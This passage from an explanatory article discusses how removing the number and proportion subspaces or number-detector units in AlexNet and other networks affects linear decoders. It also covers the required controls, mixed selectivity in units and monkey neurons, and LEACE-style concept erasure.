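Here x is the layer's activity for one image, μ is its average over the images used to train the decoder, and the columns of V are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace. The term VVᵀ(x − μ) is the projection, the part of the deviation from average that lies in the subspace. In the first two-unit example, the deviation is (3, −1) and its projection onto the proportion direction is (2, −2). Subtracting that projection from (8, 4) gives (6, 6). Measuring from the average, as in mean ablation, avoids shifting all the activity relative to the decoder.

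The researchers trained one linear decoder to report number and another to report proportion, and kept both fixed afterward. They removed the proportion subspace and measured the increase in the number decoder's average error, which they called "damage". They then removed the number subspace and measured the damage to the proportion decoder. The table shows the results for AlexNet, with number errors in dots and proportion errors in steps of a sixth.

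| | Untrained | Trained on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between subspaces | 5.8° | 31.6° |
| Overlap | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Error in number, intact | 1.85 | 1.27 |
| Error in number, proportion removed | 5.07 | 3.24 |
| Error in proportion, intact | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Error in proportion, number removed | 0.58 | 0.51 |

The angle helps explain the damage to number. The number signal that survives the removal is proportional to the sine of the angle, and is 10 per cent of its original size in the untrained network and 52 per cent in the trained one. A refitted decoder might still estimate number well from the surviving 10 per cent if there were little noise in that direction.

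The results for proportion fit this pattern less well. Removing number did slightly more damage to the proportion decoder in the trained AlexNet (0.34 steps) than in the untrained one (0.26), despite the wider angle. In ten of the 12 networks, both the trained and untrained versions judged proportion better than a decoder that always gave the same answer, and damage was greater after training in six of those ten. Only five networks allowed the same comparison for number, and damage was lower after training in four of them. These comparisons are difficult to interpret because a decoder that is less accurate before the removal has less accuracy to lose.

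As a control, Cho and colleagues removed random subspaces with the same number of dimensions, to test whether removing any one or two directions would do similar damage. This control is weak in a layer this large. A random two-dimensional subspace of AlexNet's layer contains, on average, less than 0.01 per cent of the variation in activity, so removing it should do almost nothing. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) used a more closely matched control in language models and other sequence models, removing random directions along which activity varied about as much as along the direction being tested. This serves the same purpose as matching control units for activity.

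### Changing the angle and the overlap

Training changes much more than the angle and overlap, so the researchers also edited the activity of the 12 trained networks directly. To change the angle, they smoothly deformed the activity within the two subspaces in 5-degree steps, up to 15 degrees either way, while keeping the overlap nearly constant. To change the overlap, they multiplied the spread of responses around each combination's average by a factor between 0.25 and 4, which left the angle unchanged. After each edit, they refitted the decoders and measured their accuracy, then held them fixed during the ablation.

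On average across the networks, wider angles reduced the damage but had little effect on accuracy. Greater overlap lowered accuracy and increased the damage. Cho and colleagues conclude that a readout can decode a quantity accurately without being functionally independent of another quantity.

Some of these results follow from the design. Multiplying the spread by 4 divides d' within the edited subspace by 4, so accuracy there should fall. A refitted linear decoder can compensate for any reversible linear change in activity by adjusting its weights, so a smooth change of angle should reduce its accuracy only slightly. The experiment still usefully shows that damage to a fixed decoder can rise or fall while the accuracy of a refitted one stays about the same. Likewise, if silencing number detectors lowers a fixed decoder's accuracy, a refitted decoder might still perform about as well as before.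 The averages are only descriptive, because the researchers edited one trained copy of each network.

### Units that carry several quantities

Some number detectors also respond to other numerical quantities. *Comparison of visual quantities in untrained neural networks* (2023) reports that networks with random weights contain units selective for proportion and others selective for the difference between two quantities. Both kinds of tuning arise when a unit adds up responses that only rise or only fall, which is also how number detectors are proposed to arise.

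In a conference abstract, *Multiple Numerical Representations Within Single Units of Deep Neural Networks*, Cho et al. (2026) tested whether single units could be selective for more than one of these quantities. In an untrained AlexNet, 2.82 per cent of the number-selective units also responded to the proportion of white dots, and 1.06 per cent to the difference between the numbers of white and black dots. Both shares were about twice those expected by chance. Silencing such a unit removes information about both quantities, so if the network then judged number less accurately, that would not show that the unit's role was specific to number.

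These small shares probably understate how much the two quantities mix. The number direction in the untrained AlexNet lay within 6 degrees of the proportion subspace, which is hard to explain if only about 3 per cent of detectors carry information about both. A unit can respond to proportion too weakly or irregularly to pass a selectivity test and still contribute to the subspace. The subspaces also include the activity of units that are not number detectors, which make up more than 90 per cent of the layer.

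Mixing was more common in a study of monkeys. In *Neuronal population coding of continuous and discrete quantity*, Tudusciuc and Nieder (2007) recorded 400 neurons in the parietal cortex of two monkeys that judged either the number of dots or the length of a line. While the monkeys viewed the display they had to remember, 46 neurons were tuned to number, and 14 of those were also tuned to length. Silencing all 46 could therefore impair judgements of length too.

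The untuned neurons carried information too. A classifier using 72 tuned neurons identified which of four numbers or four lengths the monkey had seen with 63.7 per cent accuracy. With 72 untuned neurons, its accuracy was 61.0 per cent, and chance was 12.5 per cent. When the classifier could use only average firing rates, accuracy fell to 42 per cent for the tuned neurons and 24 per cent for the untuned ones. Most of the information in the untuned neurons was evidently in the timing of their activity. A convolutional unit has no equivalent of this timing because it gives a single value for each image.

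A population can represent two variables separately even when some of its units respond to both. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* reports that some neurons in the primate prefrontal cortex encoded both number and a decision about whether two numbers matched, but the population represented the decision in a subspace that did not vary with number. An experimenter could in principle remove one variable from such a population's activity and leave the other, which silencing the mixed neurons could not do.

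### Removing number itself

Cho and colleagues tested number after removing the proportion subspace, and proportion after removing the number subspace. They did not silence the number detectors or test how well a readout could estimate number without the number subspace. Doing both in the same layer would show how much of the layer's information about number depends on the detectors.

In the second two-unit example, B is a number detector and A responds to both number and proportion. Mean ablation of B leaves A intact, so a refitted readout can still judge number roughly. Removing the number direction leaves activity that varies only with proportion, and no readout can recover number from it. The difference between the two losses in performance reflects the information about number that survives without the detector. Removing the number direction also weakens the proportion signal, so an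 experimenter should test judgements of both quantities after each removal.

For this comparison, the experimenter would need to remove every direction that a linear readout could use. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing a chosen concept from a network's activity, shows that linear readouts can achieve no lower average loss than a constant guess exactly when the average activity is the same for every class. This holds for any convex loss, including those usually used to train classifiers. With 30 numerosities, the differences between the averages span at most 29 directions, and removing all of them meets the condition. Removing only the single number direction that Cho and colleagues used in AlexNet may leave enough of these differences for a refitted readout to use.

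Jiang found this kind of recovery in one small network trained to track whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones. A linear readout was right 98.7 per cent of the time. After Jiang removed the direction this readout used, a refitted readout was right 98.8 per cent of the time. The activity contained more than one copy of the answer, much as two units might carry the same value.

Jiang then repeated the removal, refitting the readout each time, until it fell to chance or the number of removed directions reached a limit. The test covered five kinds of network on three tasks. On two of the tasks, removing a single direction had lowered the networks' own accuracy by at most 4.9 per cent. Removing the larger subspace eliminated 78 to 98 per cent of their above-chance accuracy in nine of the ten cases on those two tasks, while removing random subspaces of the same size eliminated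 less than 4 per cent. The networks therefore depended strongly on the targeted information, even though removing one direction had little effect. On the third task, tracking how deeply brackets were nested, removing a single direction could lower a network's accuracy by close to a third, even though a refitted readout lost no accuracy.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the guarantee in *LEACE* holds for the data used to calculate the averages, but not automatically for new data, and that nonlinear readouts may still recover the concept. They also prove that, at least when two correlated labels have only two values each, removing one label from the data as a whole must either destroy the linear signal for the other or leave the first readable among examples that share the same value of the second. If displays with more dots also had a larger total area,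 for example, removing number could remove area too, or leave number readable among displays of equal area. Number and area should therefore vary independently across the displays.

The two removals would also need different controls. AlexNet's trained layer has about 2,500 number detectors, so the control for silencing them would be equally large groups of other units with similar activity. The control for removing 29 or fewer directions would be random subspaces of the same dimension that contain a similar amount of variation. If silencing the detectors and refitting the readout lowered accuracy only slightly, while removing the number subspace lowered it to chance, most of the number information would be available from other units. If both removals lowered accuracy by nearly the same amount, the detectors would carry most of the number information that a linear readout can use.

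Before removing anything, an experimenter could check how much of the number direction lies in the detectors. A direction of length 1 gives each unit a weight, and the squared weights add up to 1. The detectors make up 5.7 per cent of the units in the trained AlexNet's layer, so their squared weights would add up to about 0.057 if the number direction were spread evenly over the layer. A much larger total would mean that the detectors contribute disproportionately to the direction, although a readout might still work without them.

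The network that Mistry and colleagues trained to report number would suit the full comparison, because the experimenter could measure how removing units and removing directions each affect the network's own answers as well as those of an added readout.
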